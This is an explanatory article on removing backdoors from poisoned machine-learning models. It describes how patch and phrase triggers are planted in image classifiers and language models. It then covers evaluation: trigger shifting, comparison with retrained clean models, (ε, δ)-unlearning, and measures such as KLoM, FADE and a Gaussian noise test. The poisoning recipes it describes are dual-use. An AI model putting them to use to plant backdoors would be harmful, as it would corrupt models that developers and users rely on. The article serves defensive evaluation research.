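# Indistinguishability from a never-backdoored model as the standard for backdoor removal

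## Backdoors, their removal and the comparison with a clean model

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. An attacker often needs access only to part of the training data, not to the model, because a small number of altered examples, the poisoned data, is enough for ordinary training to create the backdoor. Researchers have proposed many methods for removing a backdoor from a finished model, but it is much less clear how to tell whether a removal has worked. One way is to compare the repaired model with a clean reference model, which the same training would have produced from the same data without the poison.

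### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. *Illuminating the Black Box* (2025) describes a typical attack on it. The attacker takes 1,500 of the photographs, paints a white square of four by four pixels into the bottom-right corner of each and changes the label to "airplane". The developer, unaware of this, trains an image classifier on the whole set. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its answers agree more closely with the labels. When a photograph of a frog is labelled "airplane", the frog doesn't help the model predict the label. The altered photographs all contain the white square, so training reduces the error on them by linking the square to the label. The finished model classifies ordinary photographs correctly, but it classifies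 a photograph of a dog with a white square in the corner as an airplane.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced attacks of this kind in *BadNets*. They added bright pixels to a corner of handwritten digit images that is always dark in the originals, and trained a network to classify each marked digit as the next one up. The network's average error on unmarked digits was 0.48 per cent, against 0.50 per cent for a clean network, and it misclassified more than 99 per cent of the marked digits. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and a backdoored sign detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

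Backdoors in language models work the same way, with a phrase in place of the patch. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the attacker plants the backdoor during fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. The examples are questions in which the user suggests an answer ("What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito"), and the model should reply with the right one whatever the user thinks. The poisoned examples begin with the words "Quartz ledger:" and have a reply that agrees with the user. After training, the phrase changes the model's answer from Lima to Quito. A backdoor can also produce a fixed reply. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) uses a backdoor in a model that judges the sentiment of a text, where the word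 "Disney" in the prompt is meant to produce a label the attacker chose in advance.

### The usual evidence of removal

Nearly all of this literature describes a backdoored model by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it shows the backdoor behaviour, and its clean accuracy, the share of untriggered inputs it gets right. Clean accuracy alone cannot reveal a backdoor. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 100 per cent and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 88 per cent. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for several simpler kinds of classifier, with attack success never below 96.67 per cent and clean accuracy on handwritten digits changing by at most 1.15 percentage points.

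A removal method is a procedure that a defender applies to a backdoored model to get rid of the backdoor. Some methods fine-tune the model on clean data, some prune neurons, and some use gradient ascent on the poisoned examples, which trains the model to get worse at them. BackdoorBench, a benchmark for comparing such methods, scores each on two measures, which *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes as the attack success left afterwards and the clean accuracy lost. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that most defences measure success by testing the known trigger on held-out data. A method passes if attack success falls to nearly zero and clean accuracy holds.

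As an example of what can go wrong, suppose a defender repairs the airplane model and tests it on 1,000 photographs that contain the white square but no airplanes or ships.

| Model (invented figures) | Clean accuracy | Called "airplane" | Called "ship" | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 94% | 990 | 2 | 7 |
| Repaired | 93% | 4 | 905 | 80 |
| Never backdoored | 94% | 6 | 8 | 930 |

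The white square still causes the repaired model to give a wrong answer, though a different one from before. Yet the repair is a success by the two usual measures. Attack success has dropped from 99 per cent to 0.4 per cent, slightly below that of the model that never had a backdoor.

In *Don't Shift the Trigger*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that in practice plain gradient ascent moves the trigger's effect to other classes, which they called trigger shifting. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) trace it to the derivative of the training loss. A classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k and converts the scores into probabilities p_k. On a poisoned example with the attacker's label t, the loss is −log p_t. Its derivative is p_t − 1 with respect to z_t and p_k with respect to every other z_k. Gradient ascent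 moves the scores along these derivatives, so the score of the attacker's class falls and every other score rises in proportion to that class's current probability. If "ship" is the runner-up, its score rises the most, whether or not it is the true class.

Chapagain and colleagues therefore put the trigger into every test input, count how many the model still classifies by their true label, and compare the result with that of a model retrained on clean data only. In one of their settings the comparison reverses the verdict. The model was Llama 2, the task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, and the trigger was a rare sentence structure that should make negative reviews come out as positive. A method called negative preference optimization, which trains the model away from its triggered outputs, left about 6 per cent of negative reviews flipped; the authors' own method left about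 20 per cent. But the retrained model classified 79.0 per cent of all triggered reviews correctly, the authors' method 79.4 per cent and negative preference optimization only 66.9 per cent. With two classes and so few negative reviews flipped, most of the remaining errors must be positive reviews that the model now marks as negative. It had overshot. (The 66.9 is an average of three runs that differed widely, so it is a rough figure.)

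The retrained model misclassifies a fifth of the triggered reviews even though it has no backdoor, and a reader who did not know this could take every error of a repaired model for a remnant of the attack. A clean model's attack success rate is not necessarily zero either, and that rate is the one a repaired model should match. Xu and colleagues trained never-poisoned versions of backdoored image classifiers, and those they accepted as controls still scored between 0.6 and 4.5 per cent. In *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images, retraining on CIFAR-10 after removing exactly the poisoned images left an attack success rate of 1.11 per cent, compared with 93.56 per cent after removing images at random. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B, with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests, complied with 18 per cent of them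 when the trigger was absent, which the paper attributes to the model's ordinary behaviour. A method that brought that rate to zero would have done something other than remove the backdoor, though the change might be welcome.

Even clean accuracy is hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison, because a defence can lower it when there is no backdoor to remove. When Xu and colleagues applied eight defences to a never-poisoned twin, seven also lowered its accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth severely reduced it.

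### The standard

In plain words, a removal method has worked when the model it produces behaves like one that the same training procedure would have produced without the poisoned data. Let D be the training data, P the poisoned part of it, and A the training procedure. Then A(D) is the backdoored model and A(D ∖ P), trained on everything in D except P, is the clean reference model. Let U be the removal method, which takes the backdoored model and whatever else the defender has. The standard is

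U(A(D)) behaves like A(D ∖ P).

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the right-hand side, with slightly different notation, for the best outcome available to a developer who has identified all the manipulated data. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the same idea as a model that behaves as if the poisoned examples had never been in the training set.

The claim that a repaired model behaves as if it had never been backdoored is counterfactual, because it refers to a training run that did not take place. Inspecting the repaired model alone cannot settle the claim, but an evaluator can carry out the missing run, or something close to it, and check whether the two models behave differently.

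Matching the weights would be the wrong test. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, which researchers fix with a number called the seed, so two runs on identical data with different seeds end in different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that two models can have different parameters after training on the same data, or the same parameters after training on different data. Weights that carry a trace of the trigger also do not necessarily produce the behaviour. Khilar could read trigger words out of the early layers of fine-tuned models, but resetting all the scanned weights to their original values left attack success at 97 per cent.

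### Where the idea comes from

The comparison with a retrained model was used in machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model, before it was applied to backdoors. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang (2015) had several motives, including privacy and security. An attacker can corrupt a malware detector by polluting its training data, and the operator then has to make the detector forget that data. They called unlearning complete if the unlearned system gives the same prediction as a retrained one for every possible input, and measured completeness as the percentage of test inputs on which the two agree. Because training can be random, they required agreement with only one of the possible retrained systems. The predictions don't have to be correct, so a mistake that both systems make does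 not count against the unlearning.

Retraining meets this definition by construction, because a model trained from scratch on D ∖ P has never had contact with P. But retraining can be slow. In Cao and Yang's tests, retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took over a day, while their alternative took less than a second. The alternative works for learning algorithms that use the data only through a few sums, such as the number of malicious programs that contain a given feature. It keeps the sums, subtracts the contribution of the example to be forgotten, and recomputes the model, which gives a result identical to retraining.

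Deep neural networks do not allow this subtraction, because every update to the weights depends on all the updates before it. Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining faster instead. They divide the data into separate shards, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by majority vote. To delete an example, they retrain only the model whose shard contained it, starting from a copy saved just before that example was introduced. With 20 shards, this was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining on two simple tasks. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast and initially lowered accuracy by 19 points. The method is better suited to scattered requests from individual users than to removing poison. The gains from sharding lasted only while the number of requests stayed below about three times the number of shards, and 1,500 poisoned photographs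 spread at random over 20 shards would land in every shard, so every model would need retraining.

Their definition is also the strictest form of the standard. Unlearning is exact when it produces the same distribution of models as training without the deleted data would have. Approximate unlearning is any procedure that takes less computation than retraining and is meant to come close to its result. Nearly all practical methods for large models are approximate, and many have no proof of how close they come.

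Bourtoule and colleagues declined to apply their definition to poisoning. They thought it far stricter than necessary, since a victim of poisoning only needs to recover the lost accuracy. That objection is fair where poison makes a model generally worse. But a backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost untouched, so there is little to recover, and the "ship" model meets a requirement that covers only the attacker's chosen label. Something stricter than the usual two numbers seems necessary, though it may not have to be as strict as identical distributions. A defender who only wants a safe classifier has no obvious reason to reproduce a clean model's harmless mistakes.

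### What the standard leaves open

Whether a repaired model "behaves like" a never-backdoored one depends on the tests chosen. One test is attack success on the known trigger. Accuracy on triggered inputs is a better test, but two models can have the same accuracy and err on different inputs. Cao and Yang's input-by-input agreement would detect that difference. An evaluator might also try other triggers, or fine-tune the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and see how fast the backdoor returns. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this fine-tuning test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*.

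The reference model is also a choice. Taken literally, D ∖ P leaves out the 1,500 altered photographs. Xu and colleagues instead define their ideal twin by restoring each poisoned example to its original form, so that the amount of data stays the same and only the poison differs. The two models should be close for a small patch attack, but the first is what the developer would have got by throwing out the bad examples, and the second is what the developer would have got if the attacker had never touched them.

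In practice, the standard must tolerate some difference between a repaired model and a clean one, because clean models differ among themselves. The unlearning literature formally defines this tolerance. Chapagain and colleagues retrained DistilBERT, a small language model, on clean film reviews with three different seeds. Its accuracy on reviews containing a trigger word averaged 88.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points. Their repaired model's accuracy differed from that figure by 0.95 points on average, which is less than the standard deviation among the clean models.

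## Measuring how far an unlearned model is from retrained ones

Chapagain and colleagues judged their repaired model against the variation among three retrained ones. Unlearning research has a general definition of that comparison, which a public competition applied to hundreds of models at a time in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Entrants had to make a model forget ordinary photographs rather than poisoned data. Like anyone repairing a backdoored model, they had no single model to match, because retraining gives a different model with every random seed.

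### The definition

*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) defines deletion as exact when unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution. Bourtoule and colleagues use the same definition, and *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) still does. The distribution gives the probability of each model that training could have produced with different seeds.

Deep networks rarely allow exact deletion without retraining, so later definitions permit a small difference, which two numbers, ε and δ, describe. The version below follows Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, and the competition's organisers, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, who credit Sekhari and colleagues (2021) among others. Let F be the forget set, the examples to delete. For a backdoor, F would be the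 poisoned data P. A removal method U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D)) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ R] + δ

and

Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D)) ∈ R] + δ.

Pr is the probability over the random choices in training and in removal. The set R can be read as a yes-or-no test, such as "the model calls this photograph an airplane", and it contains every model for which the answer is yes. The inequalities compare how often the answer is yes for unlearned models and for retrained ones. The factor e^ε is the largest ratio allowed between the two frequencies. It is 1 when ε is 0, about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1 and 20 when ε is 3. δ is a small extra allowance, which Guo and colleagues describe as an upper limit on the probability that the ratio bound fails. When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. Because the inequalities must hold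 for every R, they limit every possible test, however much computing power it uses.

Of the two directions, the first matters more to a defender against backdoors. Let R be the set of models that have the backdoor, and suppose that clean training never produces one. The first inequality then limits the share of repaired models with the backdoor to δ. The second holds for any removal method, because its left side is zero. For other sets R, the second inequality rules out methods that never produce some of the models that retraining would. Ginart and colleagues proposed an approximate definition that bounds only the first direction, and pointed out that an observer who saw a model that only retraining can produce could conclude that it came from retraining. That is a concern for privacy, but much less of one for someone who only wants to remove the backdoor.

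The definition also applies to a method, not a single model. With δ at 0.01, a method could meet it even if one in a hundred of its repaired models kept the full backdoor. Comparing one repaired model with one retrained model proves little, because they may differ only in ways caused by their random seeds or be similar by chance.

Guo and colleagues use a linear model to show why it is not enough for an unlearned model's weights to be close to a retrained model's. The model has one weight for each input feature, all starting at zero, and one feature occurs in only a single training example. That feature's weight becomes non-zero if the model trains on the example and otherwise stays at exactly zero, so a deletion that shrinks the weight almost to zero still leaves proof that the model saw the example. A trigger is a feature of this kind, since it occurs only in the poisoned data. For triggers,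 the formal definition is stricter than a defender needs. Shrinking the trigger's weight to almost nothing would disarm the backdoor, but the model would still fail the definition at every finite ε (with δ below 1), because a non-zero weight is certain after the deletion and impossible after retraining.

Guo and colleagues proved that a single corrective step to the weights of a linear classifier satisfies the definition, provided the developer added random noise to the loss during the original training. Triantafillou and colleagues note that theory generally does not give the ε and δ of approximate methods for deep networks. An evaluator has to estimate them by experiment.

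### How the competition estimated ε

The competition ran on Kaggle from September to November 2023 and drew 1,923 submissions from 1,121 teams. The model sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups, with 96.43 per cent accuracy on test photographs. In the scenario, some people in the training data had asked for their photographs to be deleted. These photographs, about 2 per cent of the training set, were the forget set. Each entry was a program that turned the trained model into an unlearned one in roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes. Entrants did not see the photographs or the tests.

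The organisers trained 512 networks from scratch without the forget set, each with a different seed, and ran every entry 512 times to get 512 unlearned networks. They put each deleted photograph through all 1,024 networks and recorded the probability p that each network gave to the correct age group, rescaled as ln(p/(1 − p)) to bring the values closer to a bell curve. This gave 512 values from unlearned networks and 512 from retrained ones for each photograph.

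A distinguisher is a rule for guessing from one such number which kind of network produced it. The simplest rule assigns every number above a threshold to one kind. Other rules use two thresholds and assign everything between them to the kind whose numbers cluster more tightly, because some entries produced networks that varied less than retrained ones. The organisers tried many thresholds for each photograph and kept the rule that gave the largest ε, because a weak rule's failure to tell the networks apart would be little evidence of good unlearning.

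Suppose the best rule for one photograph flags 40 per cent of the unlearned networks as unlearned and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the retrained ones. Let R be the set of networks that the rule flags, and set δ to zero. The first inequality becomes 0.40 ≤ e^ε × 0.05, so e^ε is at least 8 and ε is at least ln 8, about 2.1. The rule leaves 95 per cent of the retrained networks and 60 per cent of the unlearned ones unflagged, so ε must also be at least ln(0.95/0.60), about 0.46. The estimate is the larger of these two bounds, 2.1. Although the rule misses most of the unlearned networks, it flags unlearned networks eight times as often as retrained ones. If δ were 0.05, the ratio would be (0.40 − 0.05)/0.05 = 7, and ε would be at least 1.9.

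The organisers' general formula does the same for any rule:

ε = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }.

Here, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned networks that the rule classifies as retrained (0.60 in the example). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained networks that it classifies as unlearned (0.05).

The example also shows why the organisers needed so many networks. With 20 of each kind, an error rate of 5 per cent is a single network. By chance there could have been two errors, which would have lowered the estimate from 2.1 to 1.4, or none, which would have made the formula divide by zero. Even with 512 networks, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so no finite estimate can exceed ln 512, about 6.2. The organisers counted a perfect separation as an infinite ε and discarded rules for which exactly one of the error rates was zero,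 assuming that more networks would have produced an error.

Sampling error aside, the result is a lower bound on the true ε, because the definition covers every test and the organisers used only thresholds on one output for the deleted photographs. A high estimate is therefore strong evidence that the unlearning failed, but if the estimate is low, a better test might still have found a difference.

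The organisers gave each entry points for every deleted photograph, halving the points for each additional 0.5 of ε. A photograph with ε at 2.1 earned a sixteenth of the maximum. They then multiplied the average points per photograph by the unlearned networks' accuracy relative to the retrained ones, on the retained and on the test photographs. They had considered scoring each entry by its worst photograph, but many methods did about equally badly on that measure, so they were hard to rank.

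### What the competition found

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues re-evaluated seven of the top entries alongside existing methods, using 1,024 networks of each kind. Several entries did better than the existing methods, which is progress by this measure, although the entrants had developed their methods against the competition's own score. Only some of these entries kept their lead when applied, with little or no retuning, to a second dataset, which contained handwritten characters.

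The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99 per cent of the weights in the convolutional and fully connected layers and then retrained on the retained photographs. Its score also fell the most when adjusted for accuracy. Most entries similarly had one phase that damages what the network has learned and another that restores its performance.

Two other findings are relevant to the usual tests of backdoor removal. Unlearning papers often compare a model's accuracy on the forget set with that of a retrained model. Retrained networks classified 85.6 per cent of the deleted photographs correctly, but methods whose accuracy was about equally far from that figure had very different forgetting scores, so the organisers rejected accuracy as a substitute for ε. Also, within a single method, ε varied widely from one deleted photograph to the next, and a few photographs had a high ε under all twelve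 methods examined.

The evaluation also took far more computation than the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Its most careful form, with 20 repetitions and new networks each time, required 20,480 networks trained on all the data and another 20,480 trained without the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sense only if a method's result carries over to new forget sets. During the competition, they had saved computation by starting all 512 unlearning runs from the same original network, which made one of the leading methods look worse than it was. Versions of the evaluation that used many original networks but less computation than the full one did not change the ranking.

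### Comparing margins directly

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, measured the distance between the two groups of models without a distinguisher. Their measure, the KL divergence of margins or KLoM, uses the margin, which is how far a model's score for the correct class lies above its scores for the other classes. They train 100 models without the forget set, produce 100 unlearned models, put one input through all 200 and sort each group's margins into 20 bins. If p_i is the share of retrained models in bin i and q_i the share of unlearned models, then

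KLoM = Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i).

KLoM is zero when the two histograms are identical. An empty bin could make it infinite, so Georgiev and colleagues replace zeros with 0.00001, which caps KLoM at about 12. They calculate it separately for each input in the forget set, the retained data and a held-out validation set. For each group they report the 95th percentile, so that inputs on which the method does badly still affect the result. They also report an average across the groups.

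KLoM avoids a weakness of an older test, U-LiRA, which checks whether an attacker can tell from an unlearned model's outputs which inputs it has unlearned and which it never saw. A model that gives the same output for every input gets a perfect score. In one experiment, gradient ascent came close to a perfect U-LiRA score by reducing validation accuracy by 20 per cent. KLoM would detect this damage, because retrained models don't have it. A backdoor test that only checks whether the attacker's label has disappeared has the same flaw as U-LiRA.

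By this measure, earlier unlearning methods for image classifiers were often worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to missing targets. Gradient ascent raises the loss on a deleted example, which should rise only to its level in a retrained model, but the method has no access to that level. The loss overshoots on some examples while still falling short on others. (Negative preference optimization overshot in a similar way on the triggered film reviews.) In the worst case, with a forget set of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, gradient ascent reduced the model's accuracy to 10.92 per cent, about the same as guessing, compared with 88.46 per cent after retraining.

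Their own method, datamodel matching, supplies the missing targets. In a first experiment, they took the outputs of a retrained model and fine-tuned the original model to reproduce them on the forget set and a small sample of the retained data. This came close to retraining with less than 5 per cent of its computation. Those outputs aren't available without retraining, so datamodel matching predicts them with a linear formula that estimates how each output changes when particular training examples are missing. It outperformed the earlier methods and approached full retraining, with the largest remaining differences on the retained data. To fit the formulas, they trained 20,000 models on random halves of the data, though 1,000 turned out to be enough. Even so, this much training is worthwhile only when the formulas are used for many deletions, not for a single repair.

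Georgiev and colleagues consider retrained models a somewhat arbitrary choice of reference. In their view, any distribution of useful models would do, as long as it does not depend on the forget set.

### Criticism from 2025

Evaluators often run an unlearning method several times on one trained model and report the average. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, tested this practice with 75 image classifiers per task, trained with different seeds, and ten unlearning runs on each. With I trained models and J runs per model, the variance of the average result is

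(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J),

where σ²_train is the variance that comes from the seed of the original training and σ²_unlearn the variance that comes from the seed of the unlearning run. More runs on the same model shrink only the part with σ²_unlearn. For a method called UNSIR, the average variances in accuracy on the forget set were 38.6 and 22.9 squared percentage points. Ten runs on one model therefore leave a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run on each of ten models leaves 2.5.

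The problem is worst for deterministic methods. Lanyon and colleagues ran a corrected version of SSD, which always returns the same result on the same model. Across differently trained models, its accuracy on the forget set had a standard deviation of about 21 points, but repeated tests on one model would have shown no variation. The retrained models usually varied much less. The scatter among retrained models is the noise floor, so a difference within it may be due to seeds alone. A backdoor-removal paper that retrains several clean models but repairs only one backdoored model has measured the noise floor, but not how reliable its own method is. Lanyon and colleagues found the same problem in language models, where testing several seeds is practical if the evaluator repeats only the fine-tuning. For a small Llama model, that took about ten minutes.

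For language models, the result also depends on which outputs are compared. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, examined TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about invented authors. TOFU's "forget quality" compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models assign to a fixed set of right and wrong answers. It is the base-10 logarithm of a p-value, so zero is the best score. Gradient ascent on 1 per cent of the data improved a Llama model's forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03, yet in the paper's examples the model still reproduced the original answers word for word. TOFU uses paraphrases of the right answers, and when the original answers were used instead, the score was −31.05.

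Cho and colleagues therefore let the models write the answers. For each question they draw 100 answers from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned one, and calculate how probable each model finds them. Their measure, FADE, is

FADE = E_r[ln(p_r(x)/p_u(x))] + E_u[ln(p_u(x)/p_r(x))],

where p_r and p_u are the probabilities that the retrained and the unlearned model give to an answer x, and E_r and E_u are averages over the answers that each model wrote. The E_r term is large when the unlearned model has become unlikely to give the answers a retrained model gives. The E_u term is large when the unlearned model gives answers that a retrained model would hardly ever give, and a leftover backdoor reply would be one of these. By this measure, many methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual tests had moved further from the retrained model than the original model was before unlearning.

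FADE compares the answers of particular models, whereas the (ε, δ) definition compares distributions of models. A FADE value must still be compared with the value that randomness in training alone produces, which Cho and colleagues report.

### From deleted photographs to triggers

A single person's photographs have only a slight influence on a classifier, and it can take hundreds of models to detect what remains of it. Backdoors are easier to detect because their effect is large. If clean models classify a few per cent of the marked photographs as airplanes and a repaired model classifies half of them as airplanes, a handful of retrained models is enough to show that the repair failed. Many more are needed when the difference is small, or to show that a method works reliably.

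Some differences that raise ε would not matter to a defender. For example, if every repaired model behaved like the average clean model, a rule with two thresholds could pick out the repaired models because they vary less than clean models do. The repair would then fail by the definition, even though this lack of variation poses no danger.

The more serious difficulty is that averaging over test inputs can hide a backdoor. The (ε, δ) definition covers triggered inputs, because R can be the set of models that call a marked frog an airplane, but a measurement covers only the inputs the evaluator chose. If ten of 10,000 test photographs contain the white square, and a repaired model has a KLoM of 0.1 on the ordinary photographs and the maximum of 12 on the marked ones, the average is 0.11 and the 95th percentile is still 0.1. An ordinary validation set would contain no marked photographs. Similarly,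 FADE cannot register Khilar's backdoor unless some prompts begin with "Quartz ledger:".

When the forget set is the poisoned data, it contains the trigger, but its labels are a problem because both the competition's measure and KLoM use the model's output for the "correct" class, which in this data is the attacker's label. The repaired model that calls marked photographs ships gives "airplane" a low probability, and so does a clean model, so the two could look alike. To detect the shift, the evaluator would have to use the photographs' true classes or compare the outputs for all ten classes. The model was also trained on the poisoned photographs, whereas an attacker will put the trigger on new ones. A fair use of KLoM for backdoors would therefore add new triggered inputs as a separate group and report their result separately.

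## Eight unlearning methods given every poisoned example

The 2023 competition and most other tests of unlearning measure the deletion of ordinary data, although researchers often say the same methods could also remove poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods on poison under favourable conditions. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples, which a real defender may not have, and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. They compared the results with a model retrained without the poison. None of the eight methods came close to the retrained model on every kind of poison.

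One of the two models was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The other was a 355-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned for ten epochs to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. A tenth of the computation therefore meant ten epochs for ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. The poison made up roughly 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of the training data, and most results are averages over eight runs for images and five for text.

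### Four kinds of poison

Only one of the attacks is a backdoor, and its trigger is the word "Disney". The attacker changes the labels of the 355 training reviews that contain it. Only 58 test reviews contain the word, so each accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the attack success rate.

A targeted attack makes the classifier mislabel one particular test photograph, without using a trigger. The attacker keeps the correct labels on 750 training photographs but alters the images slightly, so that a training step on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on the target with the wrong label. This attack succeeded on only about 30 per cent of the targets, and the others provide no evidence about unlearning.

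An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. The attacker first finds a set of weights with poor accuracy, then alters training photographs until their gradients cancel those of the clean data at those weights, so that training can converge to them. Pawelczyk and colleagues set no limit on the size of the alterations and concede that such an attack may be unrealistic.

The fourth kind, Gaussian poison, is harmless. It is random noise that the evaluator adds to some training examples to look for traces of it later.

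### What the methods removed

Three of the methods continue training on the clean part of the data. Gradient descent updates the whole network, noisy gradient descent also adds random noise to every update, and CFk updates only the last few layers (three in these experiments). EUk retrains those layers from scratch. Gradient ascent increases the loss on the poisoned examples alone, and NegGrad+ combines this with ordinary training on clean data. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on clean examples and diverge from them on poisoned ones. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more for the poisoned examples than for the rest.

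Gradient descent did best against indiscriminate poison. It raised the poisoned classifier's test accuracy from 81.67 per cent to 87.71 per cent, compared with 89.24 per cent for retraining, and so recovered about four-fifths of the lost accuracy. CFk and EUk, which leave the poisoned model's earlier layers unchanged, lowered accuracy further.

Against targeted poison, the same three methods usually kept the model accurate but removed little or none of the attack. Gradient ascent removed some of it from the image classifier, but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. EUk left the image classifier at about 89 per cent accuracy, but in the "Disney" experiment it left GPT-2 with an accuracy of zero. GPT-2 can score below chance because it can answer with any of 50,257 tokens, not just "positive" or "negative". One epoch was evidently too little to rebuild three of its layers.

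SSD failed at every setting that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried. Goel and colleagues had earlier found it partly successful against a patch backdoor like the white square. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to their own attacks being more adversarial. If they are right, a method's success against one attack is only weak evidence that it will work against another.

### The Gaussian test

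For the image classifier, the Gaussian test works as follows.

1. The evaluator picks some training photographs, for example 750, and draws a separate noise vector ξ for each. The vector has one random number for each of the photograph's 3,072 colour values, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The evaluator adds ξ to the photograph, keeps the label and stores ξ.
2. The model trains on the whole set, and the unlearning method then tries to remove the noisy photographs.
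3. For each of these photographs, the evaluator takes the original without the noise and calculates the input gradient g. This is the direction in which a small change to the colour values would raise the model's loss the fastest.
4. The evaluator calculates how far g and the stored noise line up:

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ‖g‖),

where ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the sum of the products of their entries and ‖g‖ is the length of g.

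If the model never trained on the noise, g does not depend on ξ, so ⟨g, ξ⟩ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers. After the division, I follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the model trained on the noisy photograph, training lowered the loss at that point. The loss tends to fall in the direction of ξ, so g points slightly away from ξ and the average of I moves away from zero. Text has no pixels, so the evaluator adds the noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

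This test doesn't require training a clean reference model, because the distribution of I is known and is the same for every model that never saw the noise, whether its developer left the noisy photographs out or restored them to their original form. The competition's organisers needed 512 retrained networks to estimate the results of retraining, whereas this distribution follows from a property of Gaussian noise. The test takes about half a minute for ResNet-18.

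In one run with 750 noisy photographs, the average of I was 0.013 for freshly drawn noise and −0.346 for the noise used in training. Noisy gradient descent brought the training-noise average to −0.234, removing about a third of the shift. The standard error of an average over 750 values is about 0.037, so the remaining shift is more than six standard errors from zero.

Pawelczyk and colleagues mostly report a detection rate instead. They set a threshold on I that wrongly flags 1 per cent of fresh noise vectors, then measure the percentage it flags among the vectors used in training. For a retrained model, the detection rate would also be 1 per cent.

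| ResNet-18, 1.5% of the data poisoned | Test accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, nothing removed | not reported | 2.8% |
| Gradient descent | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| CFk | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| EUk | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| Retrained | 89.9% | 1.0% (by construction) |

All the rates are low because a single noise vector is hard to recognise, and differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. Still, the methods that kept the model accurate barely weakened the trace. Gradient ascent weakened it more, but left the model almost 28 points less accurate than retraining did. Noisy gradient descent was the best compromise for images. On GPT-2, with 2.5 per cent of the reviews poisoned, it reduced the detection rate from 14.3 to 11.0 per cent at a threshold that flags 10 per cent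 of fresh noise. However, accuracy fell to 81.4 per cent, compared with 88.5 per cent after retraining.

The test checks the removal method, and it is easy to run and its results are hard to dispute. It gives no direct evidence about an attacker's backdoor, because it works only on noise that the evaluator planted, and a trace of that noise is harmless.

### Membership tests that pass almost everything

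Unlearning papers more often use membership inference, which predicts whether a model was trained on a given example. Models usually have a lower loss on their training data, so the standard version classifies an example as a member if its loss is below some threshold. After successful unlearning, the deleted examples should be no more likely to fall below that threshold than examples that were never in the training data.

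Pawelczyk and colleagues ran this test on a ResNet-18 before and after noisy gradient descent. At low false positive rates, it did no better than chance even before unlearning, when the model had been trained on the examples, so a pass after unlearning is not evidence that the unlearning worked. The Gaussian test did distinguish both the original and the unlearned model from a clean one. It would be sensible for evaluators to run any test on the backdoored model first, to see whether that model fails.

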